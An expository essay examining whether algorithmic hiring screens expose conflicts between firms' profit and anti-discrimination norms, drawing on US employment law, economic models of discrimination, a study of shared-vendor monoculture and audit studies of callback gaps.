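# Whether hiring algorithms expose conflicts between firms and society

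## The claim and the terms it rests on

Many employers now use software to score, rank or reject job applicants before any person reads their applications. Much of the public argument about this software concerns discrimination, because a program that learns from past hiring can repeat the prejudices behind that hiring. Some scholars accept this but point out that whoever builds such a program has to write down what the firm is looking for. Anyone with access to the finished program can also run it again on an altered application to see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a manager's judgment. These scholars conclude that the programs expose conflicts between what is profitable for a firm and what society's moral and economic norms demand, which managers' discretion had kept hidden.

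### The real estate lawsuit

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make the point with an invented lawsuit. Both sides agree that a real estate company has hired fewer women than men. A rejected applicant points out that she and most of the other women who applied have more years of schooling than the men who were hired. The firm replies that it considers schooling but cares more about work experience, and that the men had more of it. Her lawyers answer that the firm thought of experience only afterwards, as a pretext.

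The case stalls at this point because the firm never had a formula. Its managers looked at each applicant as a whole and formed a sense of who would be the "best worker". Her lawyers question the managers on the stand, but they reveal nothing. Employees who overheard the managers talking about women then testify, and the conversations they describe are ugly but not decisive. The managers may have chosen based on experience, or they may have preferred men without knowing it, and nobody in the courtroom can show which.

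If a program had done the screening, the plaintiff could ask for the program and the data behind it. Her experts could rerun applications like hers with only the sex changed. They could also see what the firm had set the program to select for (first-year sales, in the story) and ask whether another target would have served the business about as well while letting more women through.

The story's assumptions are a little convenient, as its authors more or less admit. It is set in what they call a well-regulated world, where the firm has stored the program and the data and must hand them over. Without such rules, they think, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

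### Four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. A conflict exists. Some way of hiring pays the firm and breaks a norm that society holds it to.
2. Human discretion hides the conflict, so nobody has had to state it or settle it openly.
3. A screening system exposes it, because the system's goal is on record and its decisions are repeatable.
4. Exposure leads to a better settlement than people reached while the conflict was hidden.

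Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If the women in the lawsuit would have sold as many houses as the men, the firm was losing money through prejudice, and profit and fairness did not conflict. Discretion may also hide less than the claim requires, because although a court cannot see into one manager's decision, a statistician can often find a pattern in thousands of them. A program exposes very little if the firm throws away the training data, or if the program's maker keeps its workings secret to protect its business. And people who learn of a conflict may settle it in the firm's favour, or settle it worse than they did when they could ignore it.

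The passage in Kleinberg and colleagues that comes closest to making the whole argument concerns an unprejudiced employer who is "simply trying to succeed in business". The law forbids this employer to act on customers' tastes or on true statistics about men and women, and so makes the firm give up some profit for a social goal. When people did the hiring, hardly anyone could see how much profit the firm gave up, because so little of the decision was in numbers. A program puts the tradeoff in numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a choice between two programs, one of which would find workers who are 1 percent more productive but would cut the number of minority hires by 10 percent. Few managers have ever had to decide whether a gain in productivity is worth a loss in minority hiring with both stated so exactly.

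A year later, the economist Diane Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller made a similar point about government. Their paper, *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), suggested that the need to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that had been implicit. The claim is tentative and concerns what becomes visible, so people can accept it without believing that anything improves as a result.

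In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020), Coyle herself grants that programs force hidden aims into view but doubts that this resolves anything, since compromises often work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". Other critics deny that there is much exposure. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows warns that unregulated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

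*Limits of value transparency in machine learning* makes the philosophical version of the same complaint. It says that values enter a program through the choice of what to predict, through judgments about which mistakes are tolerable, and through "specification gaming", where a system meets the letter of its target in a way its designers never intended. It argues that disclosing the design choices afterwards works well only for the first of these. If that is right, the lawsuit makes the claim look stronger than it is, because the problem in that case lies in the choice of what to predict.

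### What a screening system is

A screening system here means any program that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants for a firm, even if a person makes the final choice. That person may interview everyone the program passes, or overrule it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that proper record-keeping would make the overrides visible too.

This kind of hiring system consists of two programs, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The firm's data can be pictured as a spreadsheet with one row for each person it hired in the past. One column records how that person did in the job, and the others hold what was on the application. The "trainer" is the procedure that searches this spreadsheet for the combination of application columns that best predicts the performance column. The search produces the "screener", a rule that assigns a score to each new application. Before using the screener,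 a careful builder checks it on past cases that the trainer never saw.

People choose the rows, the columns and the outcome to predict, but they mostly do not choose the weights. If left-handed and right-handed employees performed equally well, handedness will get no weight, and if graduates did better than non-graduates, a degree probably will get some. The data, the outcome and the training procedure more or less determine the screener. Explaining why the program rejected somebody therefore means answering two questions. The first is what the screener does with applications like that one, which an examiner generally has to learn by running it rather than by reading the code. The second is why the trainer produced that screener, which an examiner can answer only by looking at what the builders fed in and what they set the trainer to predict.

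*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a large company that trained a model to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In the paper's experiment, the model overrode the company's experienced human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Passing an interview, though, reflects the interviewers' judgment rather than performance on the job. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this sort of target perhaps the most important way for bias to enter a model by accident, because the model learns to predict the interviewers' prejudices along with their other judgments. According to the theory behind the experiment, however, a model can learn to be less biased than human screeners if they are inconsistent enough, though it can remove bias entirely only under extreme conditions.

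A firm can also screen candidates without training its own algorithm. It can give résumés to a general language model, the kind used in chatbots, with a written instruction to rate each candidate for a sales job from one to ten. A developer has already trained the model on enormous amounts of text for other purposes. The firm doesn't choose an outcome to predict or assemble data on past employees, and the instruction is all it puts on record. An examiner can still submit the same résumé twice under different names, so that half of the argument still applies. The half about stated goals mostly doesn't, because "a strong candidate" in an instruction is about as vague as "the best worker" in a manager's head.

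The 2019 argument depends on the trainer, screener and data being stored unchanged. It excludes systems that retrain continuously, such as web search and online advertising, unless new rules require firms to keep enough to reconstruct them. A language model that its developer updates every few months raises the same difficulty.

### The legal terms

Most of the terms come from US law. A protected trait is one that employers are legally forbidden to discriminate on. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. A criminal record is not on the list, so an applicant rejected over an old conviction usually has to argue that the policy disproportionately excludes applicants of one race, or rely on another statute.

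Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait, with or without hostility. For example, a firm might prefer men as managers because, in its experience, women more often leave within five years. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by a group's average because the individual's own merits are hard to observe. The preference is unlawful even if the firm's figures are correct.

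Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule shuts out one protected group more than others without adequate business justification. If a security company requires every recruit to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, and more women than men fail, the company must show a strong connection between the test and the job. Under EEOC guidelines (2024 edition), an employer choosing between two selection methods that are about equally valid should use the one with the smaller adverse effect.

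Lawyers disagree about the purpose of the disparate impact rule, and their disagreement bears on the claim. Some defend the rule as a way to catch bad motives that nobody can prove. If that is its only purpose, a program that experts can inspect makes the rule less necessary. Others defend it as a way to prevent certain groups from being kept at the bottom, whatever anyone's motive. On that view, the rule is just as necessary when a firm uses a program, which only makes the size of the effect easier to measure.

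The usual first measurement is the selection ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a firm hires 20 of 100 men and 6 of 50 women, the rates are 20 percent and 12 percent, so the ratio for women is 12/20 = 0.6.

Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is called the four-fifths rule, and it is only a warning sign. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are very small. A firm that rejects all five women who apply has a ratio of zero, but this would happen about one time in three even if each woman had a 20 percent chance of being hired.

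The rule may not last much longer. In July 2026 the National Law Review described a federal timetable for rescinding the guidelines, with final action projected for November and taking effect in January 2027. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the EEOC's benchmark but not the prohibition on disparate impact, which is in the Civil Rights Act itself and, as Burrows points out, also covers hiring by AI.

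### Three things people call bias

"Bias" is the least helpful word in this debate, since people use it for at least three different faults.

One source of disadvantage is plain error. Suppose managers at a firm give women the lowest ratings however well they work, and a model uses those ratings to predict sales. The model will underestimate women, and the firm will lose good salespeople. Correcting the error benefits everyone, but Kleinberg and colleagues stress a legal difficulty. The trainer can discover that the ratings are informative only for men if it has access to each worker's sex, and not otherwise, but discrimination law makes employers nervous about using that information.

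An inference can also be accurate and still forbidden. A firm that expects women managers to leave sooner may be right about the average. Its wish to keep managers is uncontroversial, but people object to penalizing each woman for what other women did. Deleting the column for sex may not fix the problem, because other columns can act as proxies for it.

Sometimes society rejects the firm's goal itself. Suppose a firm wants to maximise sales, and its customers buy more readily from white salespeople. The prediction that black applicants would sell less to these customers may be right about each individual as well as about the group, so neither better data nor a fairer estimate of anyone's ability would help. Society refuses to accept that the firm should earn money by catering to its customers' racial preference.

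Only the last two involve a conflict between firm and society. If a screening system reveals an error, the firm should want to fix it anyway, so even a long, well-documented list of errors in hiring software would not by itself support the claim.

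## Where a firm's interest parts from society's norms

Whether discrimination costs a firm money depends largely on its source. An owner who dislikes a group of workers usually loses money by acting on that dislike. But a firm can profit from discrimination if it gives in to its customers' dislike of a group, or if it dislikes no one but judges applicants partly by their group's average.

### The employer's own prejudice

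The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that prejudice in the labour market works like any other expensive taste. Suppose that black and white workers each produce $50,000 of output a year, but so many employers avoid black workers that these workers have to accept wages of $45,000. An employer who insists on white workers then pays $5,000 more for each of them and gets no extra output. An employer without this prejudice hires black workers, charges lower prices and grows. As such firms compete for black workers, those workers' wages rise and the prejudiced firms lose business. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that "only the least discriminatory firms survive" in the long run.

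The size of the wage gap in this model depends on how many employers discriminate and how many black workers need jobs, as Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains. If there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire all the black workers, those workers can avoid the prejudiced ones.

Prejudice has nevertheless survived a good deal of competition. High barriers to entry protect firms that discriminate from being undercut by new ones, according to course material from the Open University. Looking for work also takes time, and workers who can't afford to keep searching will accept a worse offer. Lang and Lehmann, in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, report that models with this feature produce wage gaps even when strong prejudice is not widespread. *Market Competition and Discrimination* describes an experiment in Bangladesh in which professional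 rice buyers judged samples that researchers had randomly labelled with ethnic majority or minority names. The buyers rated the quality the same, but local buyers, who face little competition for the farmers' rice, offered minority farmers less.

The sociologist Devah Pager looked for Becker's effect among employers in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016). In 2004, teams of black, white and Latino testers with matched résumés had applied for jobs at businesses in New York, and Pager traced 139 of these businesses through the financial crisis. By 2010, 36 percent of those that had discriminated against the black tester had closed, compared with 17 percent of the rest. Differences in size, sales and industry did not explain the gap. The result fits Becker's theory, but it rests on about a dozen closures among 33 discriminating firms. Pager also concedes that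 managers who hire on gut feeling may run the rest of the business badly, so discrimination may not have caused the closures.

An honest mistake about a group costs money in the same way, since a firm that underrates women will overpay for men. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, thought such mistakes were even less likely to last than prejudice, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money. In a footnote, they allowed that a mistake could last if every current and potential employer made it.

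### Customers and co-workers

Competition doesn't help when the prejudice belongs to the customers. If shoppers will pay more to deal with white staff, an employer who ignores that preference loses sales to one who caters to it. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* notes that this can last as long as customers are willing to pay for it. Prejudiced staff want higher wages for working beside people they dislike, and a firm can avoid that cost by segregating its jobs. It might save money by putting women in one department and men in another, even if its managers don't share the prejudice.

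Kleinberg and colleagues point out that US law forbids employers to discriminate to satisfy prejudiced staff or customers, just as it forbids them to act on their own prejudice. But obeying the law may make a prejudiced employer more money, while it loses money for an employer whose customers are prejudiced.

### Judging by the group average

Discrimination can also pay when nobody involved is prejudiced. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described an employer who cannot see how good applicants are and has only a test score to go on. In Aigner and Cain's version of the model, the employer's best estimate is:

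expected quality = (1 − r) × group mean + r × test score

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in quality rather than luck on the day. It ranges from 0 for a useless test, when the employer knows only the group's average, to 1 for a perfect test, when the group doesn't matter. Between these extremes, the formula moves each score towards the group's average, because an unusually high score is probably partly due to luck.

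Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.6. One comes from a group with a mean quality of 60, the other from a group with a mean of 50.

- Group mean 60: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66
- Group mean 50: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62

A firm that requires an estimate of at least 64 hires one applicant and rejects the other. In effect, it sets two pass marks, about 67 for the first group and 73 for the second.

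The firm gains by this. A rival that ignored the groups and hired everyone who scored 70 or more would take the applicant with an estimate of 62 and reject someone from the higher-scoring group who scored 69 and has an estimate of 65.4. Over many hires, the rival would end up with worse staff. Competition, which worked against Becker's prejudiced employer, here works against the employer who treats equal scores equally.

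The estimates are right only on average. If quality in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, the rejected applicant is the better of the two about one time in three. But the law would forbid the practice even if the errors were much rarer, because the ban on disparate treatment reflects what Kleinberg and colleagues call a commitment to a kind of neutrality. An exception for accurate averages would also give the least protection to the groups with the lowest averages, some of which are low because of earlier discrimination.

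Economists and lawyers define discrimination differently. For Aigner and Cain, a group suffers economic discrimination when its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity, so an employer who pays everyone according to an unbiased estimate of their productivity isn't discriminating between groups. Legally, the same conduct is disparate treatment.

The groups don't have to differ in ability. Suppose both have a mean of 60, but the test's reliability is 0.6 for one group and 0.3 for the other, perhaps because of a language barrier. A score of 80 then yields ability estimates of 72 and 66, while a score of 40 yields 48 and 54. The errors cancel out across each group, but firms hire the applicants with the highest estimates. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model in which employers receive more information about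 one group than about the other. As the number of applicants per job rises, the probability that every job goes to the group employers know more about approaches 1.

### Costs that fall outside the firm

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. A year later Arrow asked whether hiring itself could create it. If employers expect few people in a group to have trained for skilled work, they demand stronger proof of skill from that group. Its members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, which confirms the employers' expectation.

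Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model how two groups with identical abilities can stay different indefinitely because employers expect different things of them. Firms see only a noisy test result, and workers train if the cost is less than what training adds to their expected pay. As an invented example, suppose the skilled job pays $10,000 more. With an easy pass mark, 90 percent of trained and 40 percent of untrained workers pass, so training adds half of $10,000, or $5,000, to expected pay. With a hard pass mark, the figures are 30 and 5 percent, and training adds only $2,500. Workers whose training would cost between $2,500 and $5,000 therefore train only under the easy mark. If employers expect less of one group and set it the hard mark, fewer of its members train.

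Firms in this model would also be better off if more workers trained, but a single firm can do little about it. If it lowers its pass mark, it immediately hires untrained people and hardly changes what school-leavers can expect from other employers. Some workers also might not welcome a change, because in some later models that Fang and Moro survey, more training in one group reduces the return to training in the other.

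Expectations can also be self-fulfilling after hiring. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research by Glover and others (2017) at a French grocery chain, where minority workers were less productive under managers who scored higher on a test of implicit bias. Those managers interacted less with their minority workers, who then put in less effort.

A rejected applicant who soon finds similar work elsewhere has lost little. If every employer makes the same calculation, though, the applicant stays unemployed, and the firms bear almost none of the consequences. The public pays benefits and loses tax revenue, and if the applicant has a criminal record, it may also bear the cost of further crime. Some applicants give up looking for work. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that long unemployment can use up savings, damage health and make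 the next interview less likely.

### When employers share a vendor

People who apply to four employers may not get the four separate judgments they would normally expect if all four employers bought their screening systems from the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models a firm's choice between making its own ranking of candidates and using a more accurate one that its competitors also use. A firm has an obvious reason to want the more accurate ranking, but a candidate near the bottom of it is near the bottom at every firm that uses it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes the general hypothesis that systems with shared components will produce more uniform outcomes, while granting that managers with the same prejudices already reject similar people.

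The main evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the records of the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play short computer games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between late 2018 and 2022. The vendor trained each model to distinguish an employer's existing staff in a given role from other people. Most models served only one employer, but an applicant's game results were reused if they applied for another job screened by pymetrics within 330 days.

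Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down 42 percent of applicants, the average rate, only about 3 percent would have failed at all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, which is also more than chance predicts. The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant passed at least 52, so the vendor had not shut any of them out completely. But people who applied fairly widely would have needed 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' results had been independent.

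It is harder to say how much of this the vendor causes. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked statistically independent. But the experimenters deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, so employers who judged them well would often reject the same people even if they judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. They also studied only one vendor, whose games may work quite differently from software that reads résumés.

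Even so, a shared vendor could create the exception in Aigner and Cain's footnote. If every employer in an industry buys models that underrate the same people, no rival is left to hire those people cheaply and prove the others wrong. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) also reports a moral argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that exclusion on this scale is unfair to the people it affects, even if the models' overall accuracy is high. Discrimination law may not help these people, because they may not share a race, sex or other protected trait.

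### What makes profitable discrimination wrong

The law treats rejecting the applicant with an estimate of 62 as a wrong, but philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Some say the employer disrespects the applicant by treating them as a lesser person. This account fits Becker's prejudiced employer much better than Phelps's, who would use the same formula in the other group's favor if the averages were reversed. Defenders of the account can answer that a practice may demean people regardless of what anyone feels. A shop with a separate entrance for one race insults those who have to use it, even if the owner built it only to please customers.

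If discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, the employer's attitude doesn't matter. This view explains why exclusion by many employers is worse than exclusion by one, and why it matters that a group is already badly off. It has trouble explaining what is wrong with a single rejection. When ten people apply for one job, nine must lose, and if a rejected applicant gets an equally good job the next day, the harm is trivial, but the rejection still looks like discrimination.

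The applicant might instead complain that they scored 70 and then lost marks for what other people did. Aigner and Cain thought this demand to be treated as an individual was much less clear than it sounds. They asked whether a test score is a person's own characteristic, or whether it too places the person in a group, the people with that score. Any employer who uses evidence generalises from other people. The applicant can still make a more modest complaint, that employers should look harder at the applicant before they fall back on race or sex. If the firm in the example raised the reliability of its test from 0.6 to 0.9, the estimates would be 69 and 68, and it would hire both. But better tests cost money, and a firm that seeks only profit will not buy one unless the improvement in its hires is worth the price.

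An examiner of a screening system would look in different places depending on which of these accounts they applied. The stored program and data are a good record of what information the firm used about each applicant. They contain much less about harm, because harm depends on what other employers do. A program has no attitudes, so an examiner looking for disrespect would have to look at the people who built or bought it.

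### Whether firms should bear the cost

A firm may agree that the exclusion is bad and still ask why it should pay to end it, since it did not run the schools that left one group with a mean of 50. On this view, if society wants that group hired, taxpayers should fund training or subsidise wages rather than leave the cost to whichever employers receive the applications. An unfunded duty also gives firms a reason to avoid it, for instance by opening branches where few members of the group live. Kleinberg and colleagues lend the argument some support by observing that forbidding an unprejudiced employer to act on true averages is closer to affirmative action than people often think.

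This is a good argument against expecting one firm to act alone, but a weaker one against a law that also binds its competitors. If every shop has to hire fairly, customers who prefer white staff can't take their business elsewhere, so obeying may cost each shop very little. Employers can also be part of the problem, as in Coate and Loury's model, where employers' own pass marks help keep the group's average low. If the wrong is disrespect, a subsidy is an odd remedy, because paying firms to stop rejecting people for their race suggests that the firms were entitled to do it.

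### Mistakes and conflicts

*The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (Slee, 2019) is mostly about online platforms, but its distinction between two kinds of problem also applies to hiring. A better algorithm would resolve some complaints, but other problems come from clashing incentives, which greater accuracy doesn't remove. When managers misjudge people or indulge a dislike at the shareholders' expense, their bias costs the firm money, so exposing it serves both the firm and society, though an owner who knowingly accepts the loss may not welcome the exposure. If the firm profits by pleasing prejudiced customers or by relying on an accurate group average, exposing the practice reveals a conflict, and somebody has to decide whether the firm's interest or society's norm gives way.

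## Why human hiring decisions are hard to question

Asking hiring managers is an unreliable way to learn whether a firm suspected of discriminating does so out of prejudice or for profit. Some managers would lie. Others would answer honestly but be wrong, because people are often poor judges of what influenced their own choices.

### Honest answers that are wrong

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 people picked the best-quality pair of nylon stockings from four identical pairs. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

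Another experiment in the paper, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to hiring. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether readers expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then estimated how much each of these five factors had influenced each rating. Because different readers had seen different versions, the experimenters could compare these estimates with the factors' real effects.

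On intelligence, the readers were almost exactly right, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimated and real effects. On the other three ratings the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so their accounts were little or no guide to the real effects. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect somebody's opinion. Their guesses closely matched the readers' accounts and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as a stranger could, rather than by remembering how they made it. The plausible explanation was accurate for intelligence because academic success is widely seen as a sign of it.

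This conclusion is probably too sweeping. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position only to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists criticised the statistics, and their reanalysis of the job-applicant data found that the readers had some insight into their own reasoning. Even so, a sincere explanation can be wrong, and a listener cannot tell when it is, which is enough to create a problem for a court.

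Some managers should be able to explain their decisions more accurately than others. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to be fairly accurate about how they weigh an application, because they follow rules they were taught. They also expected people's accounts to become less accurate with time. A manager who hires on general impressions and has to explain a rejection in court two years later is therefore less likely to be accurate than one who follows set rules and is asked soon after the decision.

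### Reasons that follow the preference

Unlike the shoppers, who had no reason to prefer the stockings on the right, a manager who would rather hire a man has a preference to justify, and can find a respectable reason for it when comparing most pairs of applicants.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, report six studies of this kind of justification in hiring and college admissions. In one, participants chose a foreman for a construction company. Two résumés stood out, one for education and the other for experience. When the résumés did not reveal anyone's sex, about three-quarters of participants chose the candidate with more education, and about as many did so when that candidate was a man. Fewer than half did so when that candidate was a woman. According to Payne and Cameron (2010), in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, participants cited education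 to explain their choices in every version except the one where the woman had more of it, where they cited experience.

The real estate firm in the invented lawsuit offered the same defence, that it cared about schooling but cared more about experience. Nobody could refute any one participant who said this, since many people sincerely think a foreman needs experience above all. The bias is visible only because the experimenters could compare groups that saw the same two résumés with the applicants' sexes swapped.

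The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar shift in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Their participants considered either a man or a woman for the job of police chief, and the applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants decided that the job required whichever quality the man had, though they did not think him more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same file. For a professorship in women's studies, the criteria shifted in the woman's favour. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. A firm could have its managers write down their criteria in advance, so this benefit doesn't depend on software.

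Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* that people form justifications while they are still evaluating candidates, not only after choosing one. This makes managers harder to catch out than if they invented all their reasons afterwards. Payne and Cameron add that, in later studies, people who had justified a choice this way remembered the criteria less well. A manager who is later asked about a decision may therefore be unable to give a more accurate account of it.

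These were laboratory experiments, mostly with students who were not making real hires or running a business, and some similar experiments have found little bias in the choices themselves. The experiments show how a biased choice can seem reasonable, but they are weak evidence of how often real managers make biased choices.

### Proving pretext

American courts have a procedure for cases in which an employer gives an innocent reason for rejecting an applicant and the applicant doesn't believe it. It comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a black mechanic, who then joined protests against its treatment of black workers. In one protest, demonstrators stopped their cars on the roads to the plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and the company turned him down,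 citing that protest.

The procedure, as later rulings have refined it, has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group, that they applied for a job they were qualified for, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer offers a legitimate reason for the rejection. It has to produce some evidence for the reason, but it doesn't have to prove that this was the real one.
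3. The applicant tries to show that the reason is a pretext, and must finally persuade the court that the employer discriminated.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third step, proving pretext. The Supreme Court suggested that Green look for white workers who had done something equally serious but whom the company had kept or rehired. He had his chance to prove pretext when the case returned to the lower courts, and he lost.

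Such comparisons require similar candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired ten people in five years for a job where twenty qualifications might matter. Probably no two candidates match on all twenty, and the firm can always point to one on which the successful candidate was better. If the lawyers compare job performance instead, they have to decide how to measure it. This is difficult even for a cashier, who could be judged on punctuality, whether the till balances, or whether customers come back.

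An applicant who discredits the employer's stated reason for rejecting them may still lose the case. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves the reason may conclude that the employer discriminated, but does not have to. The employer might be hiding something embarrassing but legal, such as a personal grudge.

The law professor Linda Hamilton Krieger raised a deeper objection in *The Content of Our Categories* (1995). In disparate treatment cases, courts look for a motive, but she argued that many biased decisions result from unintended errors people make when they sort others into categories. The third step works best against a manager who knows the true reason and conceals it, and the participants who chose the experienced man over the educated woman may not have been concealing anything.

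Workers can use statistics to show that discrimination was a firm's regular practice, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that they can challenge subjective judgments under the disparate impact rule. But a pattern across many decisions does not show what happened in any one of them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a black man sentenced to death in Georgia presented figures showing that race affected death sentences there. The Court required proof of discrimination in his own case.

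Leaving decisions to managers' discretion can even protect a firm from statistical evidence. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because Wal-Mart had left those decisions to local managers. The Court reasoned that without a common policy, the women's claims had too little in common. That argument would have been much harder to make if the company had scored all of them with one formula.

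### Sending invented applicants

Researchers can study hiring decisions without relying on managers' explanations. In a paired test, they send employers applications that are equivalent except for one signal, such as a name, and count the replies to each version.

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported the best-known test of this kind in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each randomly given a typically white or typically black name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with black names, so a white name brought about 50 percent more callbacks. According to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, a white name was worth as much as eight extra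 years of experience.

The chapter also reports a meta-analysis of such tests that found no change in discrimination against black applicants between 1989 and 2015. In tests for sex discrimination, the result depends heavily on the job. A researcher writing for The Society Pages sent employers one male and one female résumé for each opening and found that men were 44 percent more likely to get a callback for manufacturing and janitorial work.

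It is less certain what a name signals to employers. An employer may take "Lakisha" as a sign of a poorer family, or may simply prefer familiar names, and some employers may not notice the name at all. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave evidence against the first two explanations, but the argument has continued. *Testing discrimination in practice* adds that tests with invented applicants probably understate the disadvantage, because researchers give both applicants similar addresses and histories. An employer who avoids people from a mostly black neighbourhood would pass the test if both applicants lived there.

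Tests can also show where employers discriminate most. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They expected larger gaps in jobs where employers have to rely on their own judgment of a résumé than in those where they can check a certificate or test result. The callback gap between white and black men was 1.7 percentage points in office and administrative work and 5.1 points in management. In management, a black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five.

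Management jobs differ from office jobs in many ways, so Braun and colleagues put more weight on another part of the experiment. They gave some applicants, at random, a credential that employers value, such as programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs that require little judgment, white men had an advantage of roughly two points over everyone else. The two most useful credentials each narrowed that gap by about four points, enough to close it, though the estimates are imprecise. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that require a lot of judgment. The researchers could not randomise how much judgment a job requires, so some other feature of those jobs may explain the contrast. Still, the experiment provides better evidence than the laboratory studies provide that discretion gives real employers more room to discriminate.

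### Finding the firms responsible

An average gap could mean that every employer discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer too few résumés to tell. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters designed a much larger experiment to find out, which Bommasani and colleagues later compared with their vendor's records. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. They aimed to apply for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, with eight applications per job.

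The companies contacted about 25 percent of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23 percent of those with distinctively black names, a gap of 2.1 points. The relative gap was roughly 9 percent, compared with 50 percent in 2004. This doesn't necessarily mean that discrimination had declined, because large companies with personnel departments may never have behaved like the businesses that advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers.

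The gap varied widely between companies. Luck alone would produce some variation, but the researchers could estimate how much because they had applied for many jobs at each company. After they removed the part due to luck, the gaps still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. Companies with large gaps in one period or region also tended to have them in others. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. For sex, the average gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so a test that reported only the average would have missed this discrimination.

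Identifying which companies discriminate is harder than showing that some do. With 500 applications from each group and a contact rate of 25 percent, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the replies are independent. The true figure is smaller because replies about the same job tend to agree, but chance can still produce a gap as large as the average one. And if none of the 108 companies discriminated, testing each at a conventional 5 percent error rate would still wrongly flag about five of them. Kline and colleagues therefore held the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that are flagged wrongly, to 5 percent. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against black applicants, so perhaps one of the 23 was flagged by chance.

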